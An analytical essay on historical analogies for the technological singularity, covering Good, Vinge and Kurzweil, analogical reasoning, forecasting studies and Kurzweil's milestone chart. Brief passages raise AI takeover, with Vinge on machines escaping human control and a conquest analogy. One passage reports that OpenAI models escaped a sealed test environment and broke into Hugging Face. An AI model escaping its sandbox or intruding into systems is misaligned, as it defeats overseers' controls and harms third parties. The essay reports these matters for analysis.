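# Historical Analogies for the Technological Singularity and How Accurate They Are

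## What the technological singularity is and which past events it is compared with

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technological change, usually driven by machine intelligence, becomes too fast or too strange for people to predict or control. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s, and it now appears in company announcements and forecasts of economic growth. Because there is no agreed example of an earlier singularity, both those who expect one and those who doubt it often argue from other past events, such as the start of farming, the printing press, the steam engine, the electric motor, the atomic bomb and the disappearance of working horses.

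A historical analogy is an argument that because a present or future event resembles a past one in some respects, it will resemble it in others. The past event is the source case, and the event compared with it is the target case. When an economist argues that AI will take decades to raise productivity because electric motors did, electrification is the source case and AI is the target case. The argument can fail because the economist is wrong about the history of electric motors or about how closely AI resembles them.

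### Von Neumann, Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The term "singularity" entered the discussion through Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing and died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. The account is a single sentence in Ulam's words, not von Neumann's, and it doesn't mention superhuman machines or explain how the singularity would come about.

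Ulam's next page bears more directly on historical analogy. Von Neumann knew ancient history in extraordinary detail, and Ulam writes that this knowledge shaped his forecasts through a sort of "analytic continuation", the mathematician's term for extending a function from a region where one knows its values into a region where one does not. Most of his guesses about the politics that led to the Second World War, and about the fighting itself, came out right. After the war he thought a further calamity extremely likely and almost immediate, and it did not come. Ulam suspected that he took too exclusively rational a view of historical events. (An essential singularity is, in mathematics, a point to which analytic continuation cannot extend a function. Ulam does not remark on the connection.)

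The mechanism came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Parts of the idea were older than the 1965 paper. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Turing's expectation in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and at some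 stage take control, and dates Good's first version to 1959.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, applied Ulam's term "singularity" to the mechanism Good had described. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He described four possible routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. He thought von Neumann had still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he argued, people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

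Vinge compared the coming change with the rise of human life on Earth. Animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, because each solution has to be tested in the world. People can run "what if" trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a machine running the same trials at much higher speed would relate to people as people relate to other animals. The comparison fits awkwardly with his claim that at the singularity "our models must be discarded". He wrote that he had only analogies to offer about what would happen a month or two afterwards, but if every model fails, the rise of humankind can at most suggest how large the change would be. Vinge nevertheless used the ways people treat animals to guess how machines might treat people.

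The American inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, whose first chapter the Kurzweil Library hosts as *The Six Epochs* (2005). He describes the singularity as a period when technology changes so rapidly and deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. He bases this prediction on the claim that the rate at which people replace one basic technical approach with another doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly twenty thousand years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He supports the claim with charts of milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. He also expects people to merge with their machines, which makes his version more optimistic than Vinge's.

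### Three meanings of the word

By the 2000s, the word "singularity" had too many meanings. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine, including a crisis caused by growing complexity and the point when technological growth stops accelerating and begins to slow. He sorted the nine into three main groups: accelerating change, an intelligence explosion and a limit to prediction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, had made the same division in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, and had split each meaning into a modest core claim and a strong one. Arguments from history need a different kind of precedent for each meaning.

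The core claim of accelerating change is that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to the amount of change ahead. The strong claim is that the curve is smooth enough to date future inventions. Supporting either claim takes a long series of events, not a single one. Sandberg models the growth of knowledge as dX/dt = gX^φ, where X is the stock of knowledge, g is a constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential, so knowledge doubles at regular intervals and always stays finite. If φ is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Kurzweil says that his own growth rates stay finite and would only look vertical to people who had not merged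 with machines.

If intelligence grew exponentially, doubling every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, as the philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). In a hyperbolic model that he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad warns against trusting such curves by drawing an analogy with world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model extended the hyperbolic trend to an infinite population in 2026, but growth slowed.

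The natural precedent for an intelligence explosion is a process whose product sets off more of the same process. Yudkowsky chose nuclear fission, in which one splitting atom releases the particles that split others. His strong claim is that each improvement in intelligence would trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, a first improvement leads to about ten in all and the chain dies out, but if it is 1.1, the chain grows until it exhausts something it needs. Fission shows that such thresholds exist in nature, but the number for AI cannot be inferred from it, and Thorstad gives reasons to expect that the number falls as research goes on. Moore's law, the doubling of computer hardware's capacity about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because firms greatly increased the labour and capital they put into chip research while its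 productivity dropped eighteenfold.

If the singularity is a limit to prediction, a fitting analogy is a case in which those who came before could not have foreseen what came after, and Vinge's comparison with animals is the obvious candidate. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, since you would have to play as well as Deep Blue to know where it would move. The example is weaker than it looks, because a spectator who could not have guessed its moves could still have made a sensible bet on who would win.

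Yudkowsky also argues that the three core claims support one another but the strong claims contradict one another. Extending Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman machines to describe the year 2099 contradicts the claimed limit to prediction. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion, since machines that did the research would push progress above the old trend. A smooth curve through history is therefore rather poor evidence for a sudden explosion, though the same book often contains both.

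### The past events and the lessons drawn from them

Economists favour comparisons with steam power and electricity. These are general-purpose technologies, meaning that most of the economy uses them, they keep improving and they prompt further inventions. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, households and institutions after its invention. Infrastructure is the networks, supplies, standards, institutions and maintenance work that a technology needs in order to function. For example, an electric motor is of little use in a town without a power station, wiring, an agreed voltage and somebody who can repair it.

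AI also has infrastructure, and writers disagree about how much an intelligence explosion depends on it. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, distinguishes an explosion that better software alone could drive from one that also needs better chip technology and one that needs more chip production too. The last would be the slowest to start because it requires building factories.

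Several of the best-known analogies come from people who were not writing about the singularity. Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, compared workers with farm horses in 1983. The economic historian Paul David compared the computer with the electric motor in 1990, and James Dewar of RAND, an American policy institute, compared networked computers with the printing press in 1998. Robin Hanson, an economist who does write about the singularity, draws on the long-run growth of the world economy. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, drew on the Spanish conquests in America.

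| Past event | Speaker | Conclusion for the present or future case | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of humankind | Vinge | The change will be as great as the gap between people and other animals | Size |
| World population growth | Thorstad | Very fast growth can flatten out before it produces anything extraordinary | Size |
| Farming and industry | Hanson | The world economy has moved to a much faster growth rate before and could do so again | Speed |
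| Electric motors in factories | David | Gains in productivity can arrive decades after the invention | Speed |
| Railway boom of the 1830s | Kurzweil | Investors can overshoot and crash while the technology goes on spreading | Speed |
| Nuclear chain reaction | Yudkowsky | Self-improvement could run away once it passes a threshold | Suddenness |
| Printing press | Dewar | Effects that nobody intended will matter most | Outcome |
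| Replacement of farm horses | Leontief | Human labour could lose its central place in production | Outcome |
| Spanish conquests in America | Kokotajlo | A small group with modest advantages can take over a much larger society | Control |

The last column sorts the conclusions by subject. Claims about size concern how different the world ends up, and claims about speed concern how long the change takes. Electricity, for example, changed nearly everything it reached, but it did so slowly. David and Hanson can both be right about size and still disagree by decades about timing.

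The suddenness of a change depends on whether people watching the trend could have seen it coming, not on how fast it happens. Sandberg describes a case in which steady progress seems sudden. Suppose that machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from a very low start, while human intelligence stays the same. People are poor at telling apart levels of ability below the human level, so they notice almost nothing for a long time. The machines then pass through the narrow human range and exceed it, which looks like a leap to onlookers even though the rate of progress has not changed.

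Leontief's comparison concerns who gains and who loses, not who decides, since people still owned the tractors. Vinge worried about control. Disagreeing with Good, he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He still thought people would have some influence at the outset, like someone whose small push decides how an avalanche starts.

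### The claim that the singularity has begun

In 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote that AI had already passed the "event horizon". On 25 July 2026 he said on the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". He added that he had been waiting for this his whole life and expected it to be hugely positive. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

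In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) of the University of Sydney respond that the term has a precise meaning and that today's systems do not meet it. They take two conditions from Vinge, that the machine repeatedly improves itself and that its intelligence exceeds that of humans. On the first, they point out that a language model's internal values are fixed once training ends. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so, and a smarter one requires a new training run, with specialist chips and data that people have selected. On the second, they deny that human and machine intelligence lie on a single scale. A model that outperforms nearly everyone at drafting a contract will fail at something any child can do, and it has no body, needs or stake in anything.

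Their second objection undermines Altman's claim if he is held to Good's definition, which requires a machine to surpass people in every intellectual activity. A machine with uneven abilities does not qualify. Their first objection is weaker, because frozen values do not prevent a machine from designing the next one, and Good's argument never required a machine to rewrite itself while running. Riemer and Peter grant that models already generate training data and write code for the systems around them, but reply that people still start every such loop. The dispute depends on how much of the design work machines do and how much they would have to do before progress sped up, and the fact that models are frozen does not settle either question.

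The two sides may also mean different things by "singularity." That July, Altman also described a single continuing exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which is Kurzweil's idea of accelerating change, while Riemer and Peter were arguing against an intelligence explosion. Some critics think the question comes too late because the singularity already happened in the age of steam and railways.

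Others have since made claims like Altman's. In August 2026 Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, announced that the world had entered the singularity as of 1 January. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun in 2026. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, has said that humanity is only in the "foothills" of the singularity.

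## How a comparison with the past supports a conclusion and how to test it

Demis Hassabis's "foothills" and Sam Altman's "event horizon" are metaphors. They show roughly how near each man thinks the change is, but nobody could work out a date or a policy from them. A historical analogy, by contrast, leads to a definite conclusion. Philosophers and psychologists have studied how people reach such conclusions and why they are often wrong, and forecasting researchers have measured how often the resulting predictions come true.

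### The form of the argument

An argument by analogy starts from the premises that the source case resembles the target case and that the source case has some further feature. Both premises can be true even if the conclusion is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, such an argument can give its conclusion at most some degree of support.

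In 1785, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued by analogy that it was "not unreasonable" to think there might be life on other planets. Like the Earth, they orbit the sun, get their light from it, and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, proposed in 1966 writing such arguments as a table with one column for each case. Horizontal relations are similarities between columns, such as Earth and Jupiter both having moons. Vertical relations are connections within a column, such as sunlight supporting life on Earth. Reid's argument has strong horizontal relations but weak vertical ones, because sunlight is the only item on his list that obviously helps keep creatures alive.

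In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes named three parts of an analogy. Known similarities between the source case and the target are the positive analogy, and known differences are the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that the target may or may not share, as far as anyone yet knows. The conclusion always comes from this neutral part, which is very large when the target is a future event. Nobody knows, for example, whether research by machines on machines would become less productive over time, as chip research did.

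People can mean two things when they call a conclusion drawn from a historical comparison plausible. They may mean only that it deserves investigation. Charles Darwin wrote in 1860 that the breeding of domestic animals, together with the struggle for existence, made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and he took that as a reason to test the idea against other facts. Or they may mean that the comparison makes the conclusion more likely by some amount. The world economy has sped up before, which is a good reason to take another speed-up seriously but much weaker support for a specific probability or date.

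### Which similarities count

A natural rule is that an analogy gives its conclusion a degree of support p, greater than zero, that rises with the number n of known similarities and falls with the number of known differences.

In 1964, the philosopher Peter Achinstein gave a counterexample to the rule that similarity in some respects is evidence of similarity in others. Among swans, "has the same colour as" is a relation with the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, so by the rule this is some evidence that congruent line segments do too, which is absurd. The similarity is real but irrelevant to the conclusion. The philosopher John Norton concludes that no general principle makes analogies work and that each one depends on particular facts about the target case. If he is right, counting resemblances cannot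 settle whether AI is more like electricity or the atomic bomb.

Hesse set three conditions for an analogy to support a conclusion. The two cases must share observable features, the links within the source case must be causal, and no essential property or cause in the source case can have been shown to be missing from the target case.

Her demand for observable similarities is too strict, because physicists have successfully used analogies based only on a shared equation. The voltage drop along a wire equals the current times a constant, just as the pressure drop along a pipe equals the flow rate times a constant. But a shared equation supports a conclusion only if there is a shared process behind it. World population left its hyperbolic curve because people had fewer children, and machines have no obvious counterpart to that decision. The curve resembles some models of an intelligence explosion,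 but this is poor evidence that an explosion would happen, and the slowdown in population growth is poor evidence that one would fizzle out.

Hesse's causal requirement also has exceptions. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed objects attracted the fluid, so he guessed that they would also attract lightning. He knew of no cause connecting this property with the twelve resemblances, but he was right. Franklin, however, could test his guess, and he ended his list with "Let the experiment be made." Someone who compares AI with the steam engine cannot test the conclusion by experiment, and so has much more need of a known causal connection.

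Psychologists have found that people care about causes when they judge an analogy but much less when they think one up. The standard theory of how people judge analogies is structure mapping, which Dedre Gentner of Northwestern University proposed in 1983 and summarises in an encyclopedia article, *Analogy* (2025). People match things by the role they play, whether or not the things look alike. When they compare sound with light, for example, they match loudness to brightness and pitch to colour. If the source has another relation connected to the matched ones, people infer a counterpart in the target, and this inference is the analogy's prediction. They also prefer relations that a cause ties together over separate resemblances. *Systematicity as a Selection Constraint in Analogical Mapping*, by Clement and Gentner, examined this preference in three experiments.

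Remembering a suitable case, by contrast, often depends on surface resemblance. In one experiment that Gentner describes, people who had seen films such as *Jurassic Park* read about a new situation with the same underlying structure as a film's plot, and then had to invent a persuasive analogy for it. When the situation also looked like the film on the surface, 70 percent used the film, compared with 30 percent when it did not. Surface resemblance often accompanies a deeper one in ordinary life, and experts are better at recalling cases that share only the structure. Still, the first historical event that comes to mind is likely to be one that looks like the present, and that is a weak reason for choosing it.

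### Four questions to ask of a historical analogy

These findings suggest four questions:

1. Which property of the past event carries the comparison?
2. Did that property cause the outcome in the past event?
3. Does the present or future case have the property?
4. Did other past events with the same property end differently?

People who make these comparisons often don't say which property the two cases share. *AI is (not) the new* (Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton, 2026) calls such comparisons "gestalt analogies". Somebody who calls AI the new printing press may mean the scale of copying, the collapse of old authorities or the speed of cultural change, and each would support a different conclusion. The property and the predicted outcome both have to be definite. For example, "schools will have to adjust" needs less support than "schools will adjust within five years".

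Asking whether a property caused an outcome means asking whether the outcome would have happened without it. People sometimes forget that the outcome must also be known. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, recount how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. Its officials relied only on a comparison with the port of Milford Haven in Wales, which they considered the most similar site. Critics pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later, the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

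Checking whether the target has the property depends partly on noticing differences. According to Gentner, people readily notice differences between things that play the same role in both cases, such as coal in one and electricity in the other. They are presumably more likely to miss a feature that one case has and the other lacks, such as a supply network that only one of the technologies needs, because matching the two cases doesn't draw attention to it.

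Looking for similar cases can greatly change a forecast. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once belonged to a small team designing a school curriculum in Israel. He asked each member how long the team would take to finish a proposal, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then he asked a colleague experienced in curriculum projects to think of similar teams. The colleague recalled that about 40 percent of them had given up and that none of the rest had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The colleague had known about the other teams when he made his own first estimate, but he didn't use that knowledge until Kahneman asked about them.

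Collections of past cases can also suffer from selection bias, which occurs when someone picks cases in a way that favours the conclusion. The podcast *Pessimists Archive* gathers foolish fears about the telephone, the bicycle and the novel, and its makers ask why we can't trust our own history. Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* replies with leaded petrol, which caused widespread brain damage, and Freon, a refrigerator coolant that damaged the ozone layer. Adding more episodes about unjustified fears would not bring cases like these into the collection.

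The essayist makes a similar mistake in the other direction when he argues that most new things are bad because 95 percent of new consumer products fail. A product that nobody buys has not harmed anyone, so the figure is weak evidence about technologies that succeed. A fairer approach is to choose several cases before knowing where they lead. RAND's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering, and considers both similarities and differences.

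### Site, governing logic and mechanism

Qadri and colleagues use a more detailed method to find the property on which a comparison depends. They describe each technology by three coordinates. The site is the particular human activity in which the technology intervenes. The governing logic is the principle by which it organises what it handles there. The mechanism is the physical or computational process that puts the principle into practice.

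The site matters because one technology can have different effects in different places. The telegraph shortened the time between an event and its report in the news, while in commodity markets it reorganised trading and helped create modern financial speculation. Logic and mechanism can also vary separately. A library's card catalogue and a web search engine share a logic, since both point to where a piece of knowledge is, but they use very different mechanisms. A search engine and a language model both help people find things out, but the model has a different logic because it composes a probable answer from patterns in its training text.

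The three researchers argue that this contrast affects people who look for information in several ways. An index leads readers to a source with an author and an address, while a model gives a finished answer that blends its sources. Readers of that answer lose the chance to discover something on a neighbouring shelf, and the context that would let them treat a sentence from Jane Austen differently from a Reddit post. The researchers make a similar argument about encyclopedias, whose named contributors can defend or correct what they wrote. A claim appears in a model's summary because it is a frequent pattern, and readers cannot see which views were common in the training text and which were marginal.

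The coordinates are meant to separate structural consequences, which follow from the mechanism itself, from contingent ones, which depend on choices that people and institutions could still make differently. With printing, identical copies were structural, while the split in the Catholic Church was contingent, because it also needed translators and the protection of local princes. On this account, a better interface or a disclosure rule can address only contingent consequences. To change a structural one, engineers have to alter the mechanism, for instance by restricting a model to summarising documents from a fixed database that others can audit.

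Qadri and colleagues admit that the line between the two kinds "is itself contestable". Their example is the opacity of AI systems, which may follow necessarily from compressing so much text into statistical weights. It may also follow from decisions not to publish training data, build systems for auditing, or invest in research on what happens inside a model. This is awkward for them because a few sentences earlier they list opacity among the structural consequences and conclude that disclosure cannot remove it.

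Their definition makes the problem worse. They call a consequence structural if the technology cannot operate without making it possible, which is a low bar. A printing press could not operate without making religious pamphlets possible, so on a loose reading the split in the Church would also count as structural. Their claim about lost sources is open to a similar doubt. A person who reads ten articles and answers a question from memory also blends them, so some of the loss may come from getting an answer at all, whether from a person or a machine. The coordinates are still useful for finding out what two people disagree about, but the researchers do not test whether people who use them judge analogies better.

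### The calculator comparison worked through

*False Parallels* (Finn, 2025) reports that some people claim ChatGPT is simply the new calculator. They usually mean to reassure teachers that chatbots will not stop pupils from learning to write, since calculators worried teachers too and pupils still learned mathematics. The word "simply" also implies that the change will be small. In Keynes's terms, the main features compare as follows.

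| Feature | Calculator | ChatGPT | Part of the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does exercises that pupils once did by hand | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Teachers can keep it out of an examination | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Pupils must work out the method themselves first | Yes, for word problems | No | Negative |
| The same question gets the same answer | Yes | Not always | Negative |
| Schools go on teaching the skill successfully | Assumed by the speaker | Not yet known | Neutral |

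The top row gives the property that speakers usually have in mind, but it explains very little, because a calculator that left pupils unable to add would have had this property too. The property in the third row is a better candidate for the cause. A pupil solving a problem about two trains has to decide what to divide by what before using a calculator, so the calculator does the arithmetic and leaves the reasoning to the pupil. Anyone who relies on the comparison would need evidence from classrooms that this arrangement protected mathematical skills, rather than something else, such as extra teaching.

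A pupil can paste a whole question into ChatGPT and get back the argument, the examples and the wording without doing any of the reasoning first. But a calculator could also complete some exercises by itself. A child could finish twenty long divisions at home without understanding division. For that sort of homework, the comparison between ChatGPT and the calculator works quite well, and its lesson is that teachers may have to move practice into the classroom, where they can see who is doing it. The comparison also works for a pupil who writes an essay and asks ChatGPT only to correct the spelling.

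Comparing the calculator and the chatbot by site, logic and mechanism gives a similar result. In a school exercise, a calculator follows a rule exactly, and a pupil can check the answer on any other calculator. A chatbot asked about the causes of the First World War composes one of many possible answers, which a pupil who does not know the subject cannot easily check. Some chatbots pass a sum to an ordinary calculating program, and for that sum the comparison is nearly exact, but this does not show that it holds for the next question, which may ask for an opinion.

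Other source cases compete with the calculator. A pupil who pays somebody to write an essay hands over the whole question, receives a finished text and learns nothing, which is why schools forbid it. A private tutor can answer the same question and leave the pupil knowing more. Both cases share more of the relevant structure with a chatbot than a calculator does, but they support opposite conclusions about learning. In both, the result depends on what the pupil asks for and what the school will accept. So the calculator supports the narrow claim that schools can protect a skill by having pupils practise it under supervision, but gives little support to the claim that they need not worry. It also leaves open how much losing a skill would matter, because most adults get by without long division, though it is hard to say the same of putting an argument together.

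### How accurate forecasts from analogies are

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong suspected that people who forecast by analogy find one case that fits what they already think and then stop searching. They designed a procedure to prevent this and reported the results of trying it in *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007). An administrator writes a short description of the situation and recruits experts. Each expert lists as many analogies as possible, notes similarities and differences, rates each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and says which outcome the case implies for the present situation. The administrator then derives the forecast by a fixed rule, such as taking the outcome implied by the highest-scoring case.

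The test used eight real conflicts, including a threat by professional sports players to strike for a 55 percent share of revenues and a country's threat to bomb its neighbour's new dam. The researchers disguised the cases where necessary and discarded the answers of experts who recognised one. For each conflict the experts chose among three to six possible outcomes, so guessing would have been right 28 percent of the time on average. Experts who used their unaided judgement were right 32 percent of the time. Experts who used structured analogies were right 46 percent of the time, and did better than unaided judgement in seven of the eight conflicts. Those who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60 percent of the time. Discussing the problem with other people did not help.

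Structured analogies were more accurate than unaided judgement by an average of 14 percentage points, but the gain varied between conflicts. In the dam dispute they scored 92 percent against 50, and without that conflict the average gain falls to about 10 points. In a nurses' pay dispute the unaided experts did better, by 73 percent to 57. Almost everybody got the telecommunications takeover wrong by either method. Each percentage is based on only 8 to 20 forecasts.

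Green and Armstrong also did not assign experts to the two methods at random. They counted 44 forecasts as unaided judgement even though the forecasters had been asked for analogies and could think of none. They point out that those forecasts were slightly better than the other unaided ones, so this did not favour their method. Still, the experts in the 60 percent group may have known more about such conflicts and might have done well without the procedure.

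Forecasts made without a structured method can be unreliable, even when the forecaster is confident. Green's *Value of Expertise for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, a related study of the same kind of conflicts, compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices and found the unaided experts little better. *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, a press release from INFORMS, an American society for operations research, adds that 68 forecasts made with high confidence were right 28 percent of the time, while 35 made with low confidence were right 41 percent of the time. The release also mentions that asking people to act out the roles of the parties, which may work better than analogy, reduced errors by 47 percent in an earlier study. Green and Armstrong put the reduction from structured analogies at 21 percent.

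Structured analogies did better than chance in these experiments, so past cases are at least sometimes informative. This counts against the Quillette essayist's view that data about past technologies is irrelevant to new ones because, for example, driverless cars collect personal data and create security risks that the first automobiles did not. But pay disputes and takeovers are common, they end within months or years, and someone can list their possible outcomes in advance. None of this is true of a singularity. The experiments are good evidence for searching widely for past cases and scoring them openly, but not for the soundness of any particular comparison between AI and an earlier technology.

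A structured procedure can also go wrong at the start, in how the target is described. Green and Armstrong later applied their procedure to what they called the "global warming alarm movement". The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), found the general approach appealing but the execution "disturbingly flawed". Experts asked for cases similar to an "alarm" will tend to list alarms, and a list of pollutants that turned out to be dangerous might have led to a different forecast.

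### What speakers gain from a comparison

Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, argues that American leaders used historical analogies to decide whether to go to war in Vietnam, as well as to justify the decision. He bases this on interviews with senior officials and declassified documents. Three analogies were especially important. Leaders had learned from the Munich agreement of 1938 that giving way to an aggressor invites more aggression, and from the Korean War that American troops could save a threatened ally. The third, Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954, was a warning. It was the closest of the three in place and opponent, but the United States sent its troops anyway. Khong also uses psychology to explain why policymakers often reason badly from analogies. The Vietnam decisions suggest that knowing of a competing analogy does not ensure that people give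 it enough weight.

People also use history to persuade others about AI. In some experiments that Gentner reviews, people produced many more analogies when they had to persuade someone than when they had to remember a similar case. Finola Finn, a historian at the University of Luxembourg, finds that writers in newspapers and on Reddit often liken AI to the Industrial Revolution or the printing press, and image generators to the camera. Some do this to call for caution and regulation. More often, she argues, the comparison makes adopting AI seem normal by suggesting that people have been through this before. She cites the chief technology officer of OpenAI and the president of Microsoft as industry leaders who have used history to make the disruption look smaller and the change look inevitable.

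The spread of a technology looks inevitable in large part because the technologies people remember and compare with AI are mostly the ones that spread and stayed. Freon also spread, but governments then agreed to ban it. Finn's argument is about what speakers do, and their speeches don't show whether audiences end up calmer about AI. Instead of dismissing such comparisons, she wants historians to offer more precise ones that show bias and concentrated power as well as possible benefits.

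The same history can support opposite conclusions. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* responds to fears that AI will impoverish people or take control by saying that most inventions have done both good and harm. This could be taken as reassurance, but the article uses it to argue for regulation, because governments' responses were crucial in limiting the harm.

Companies can also use historical comparisons to persuade investors. The business-history blog The Past Speaks, in *Using History to Think About Generative AI* (2024), calls the use of the past to persuade "rhetorical history". Economists teach that general-purpose technologies such as steam power take a long time to pay off, so a company that describes its product as one can use this to explain late profits. The blogger also guesses that the name ChatGPT alludes to the economists' abbreviation, GPT, but this is doubtful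 because the letters stand for "generative pre-trained transformer".

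## Charts of accelerating milestones

When someone compares AI with a single past event, the choice of event largely determines the conclusion. Ray Kurzweil tried to avoid this problem by using dozens of events, from the first living cells to the personal computer, and arguing from the time between them. The gaps get shorter towards the present, so he concludes that progress has been speeding up for billions of years and will continue to do so.

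### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He argues that each stage of both produces better methods, which help produce the next stage, so the rate of progress grows exponentially. As a process becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into it, and the growth rate itself rises. Each method eventually reaches its limit, and Kurzweil expected chipmakers to reach the limit of shrinking transistors by 2019. But he argues that a new method then takes over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes, so overall growth continues.

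Kurzweil estimated that a fundamental change took tens of millions of years during the Cambrian explosion, when many of the main animal groups appeared. By AD 1000 it took a century or two, and by 2001 a few years. His figure of 20,000 years of progress in this century follows from his estimate that the rate of progress doubles about every decade. If the first decade ran at twice the rate of the year 2000, the second at four times and so on, the ten decades would add up to about 20,000 years. A rate that doubled smoothly would give about 15,000.

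Kurzweil also wrote, in *Reinventing humanity*, that another "20 years" of progress would take 14 years and the same again only seven. Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, replies that this becomes absurd if taken literally and extended. Halving the time at every step would fit infinite progress in before 2028. But a rate that doubles every decade doesn't halve the time at every step. After 14 and seven years, the next two blocks would take nearly five years and then about three and a half, and the series has no end date. Bess's argument that exponential growth cannot last in practice is more convincing.

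### The Countdown to Singularity chart

Kurzweil's 2005 book illustrates the law with a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". His source notes, also titled *Countdown to Singularity*, describe the axes. The horizontal axis gives the number of years since an event, and the vertical axis gives the number of years from that event to the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step along them multiplies the number by ten. A transcription by a GitHub user, inspired12, in *Countdown to Singularity (Log and Linear)*, lists the chart's 22 events, including these:

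| Event | Years ago | Years to the next event | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | 3.7 billion | 2.4 billion | 65% |
| Cambrian explosion | 550 million | 220 million | 40% |
| Apes (superfamily Hominoidea) | 32.5 million | 25.5 million | 78% |
| Spoken language | 1 million | 700,000 | 70% |
| Agriculture | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| Printing, experimental method | 550 | 325 | 59% |
| Personal computer | 27 | 14 | 52% |

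The events fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present. The source notes cite specialist work for the dates, such as a 1999 paper on traces of carbon in Greenland rocks for the first life, but don't explain why these 22 events were chosen over others. Much of the list traces human ancestry through smaller and smaller groups: mammals, primates, apes, the human family, the genus *Homo* and finally *Homo sapiens*. A biologist could trace the ancestry of bumblebees in the same way and find shrinking gaps too.

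A straight line can also appear when history has not sped up at all. Suppose that notable events happen at a steady rate, but the share that people remember is inversely proportional to how long ago they happened. Someone compiling a list might then include events from 9,000, 3,000, 1,000 and 333 years ago. The first three are followed by gaps of 6,000, 2,000 and 667 years, each two-thirds of the event's age. If a is the age and g is the gap, then g = (2/3)a, so log g = log a + log(2/3). On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with a slope of 1, which is what the Countdown chart looks like.

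The logarithmic axes make the line look even straighter. Every event on the list has already happened, so the gap between one event and the next can't be longer than the age of the earlier one. Any gap of at least a tenth of that age therefore falls within one tenfold step of the diagonal, on a chart that covers about eight such steps. In all 22 of Kurzweil's rows, the gap is between 40 and 78 percent of the age, a wide spread that is hard to see at this scale.

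People in any century who remember recent events more fully than distant ones would draw a chart of milestones accelerating toward their own time. A monk in the year 1000 might list events from about 8000 BC, 2000 BC, AD 1 and AD 667, each about a third as long ago as the one before. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, makes this objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. He argues that a chart-maker in 1800 would have concluded that the singularity was arriving then.

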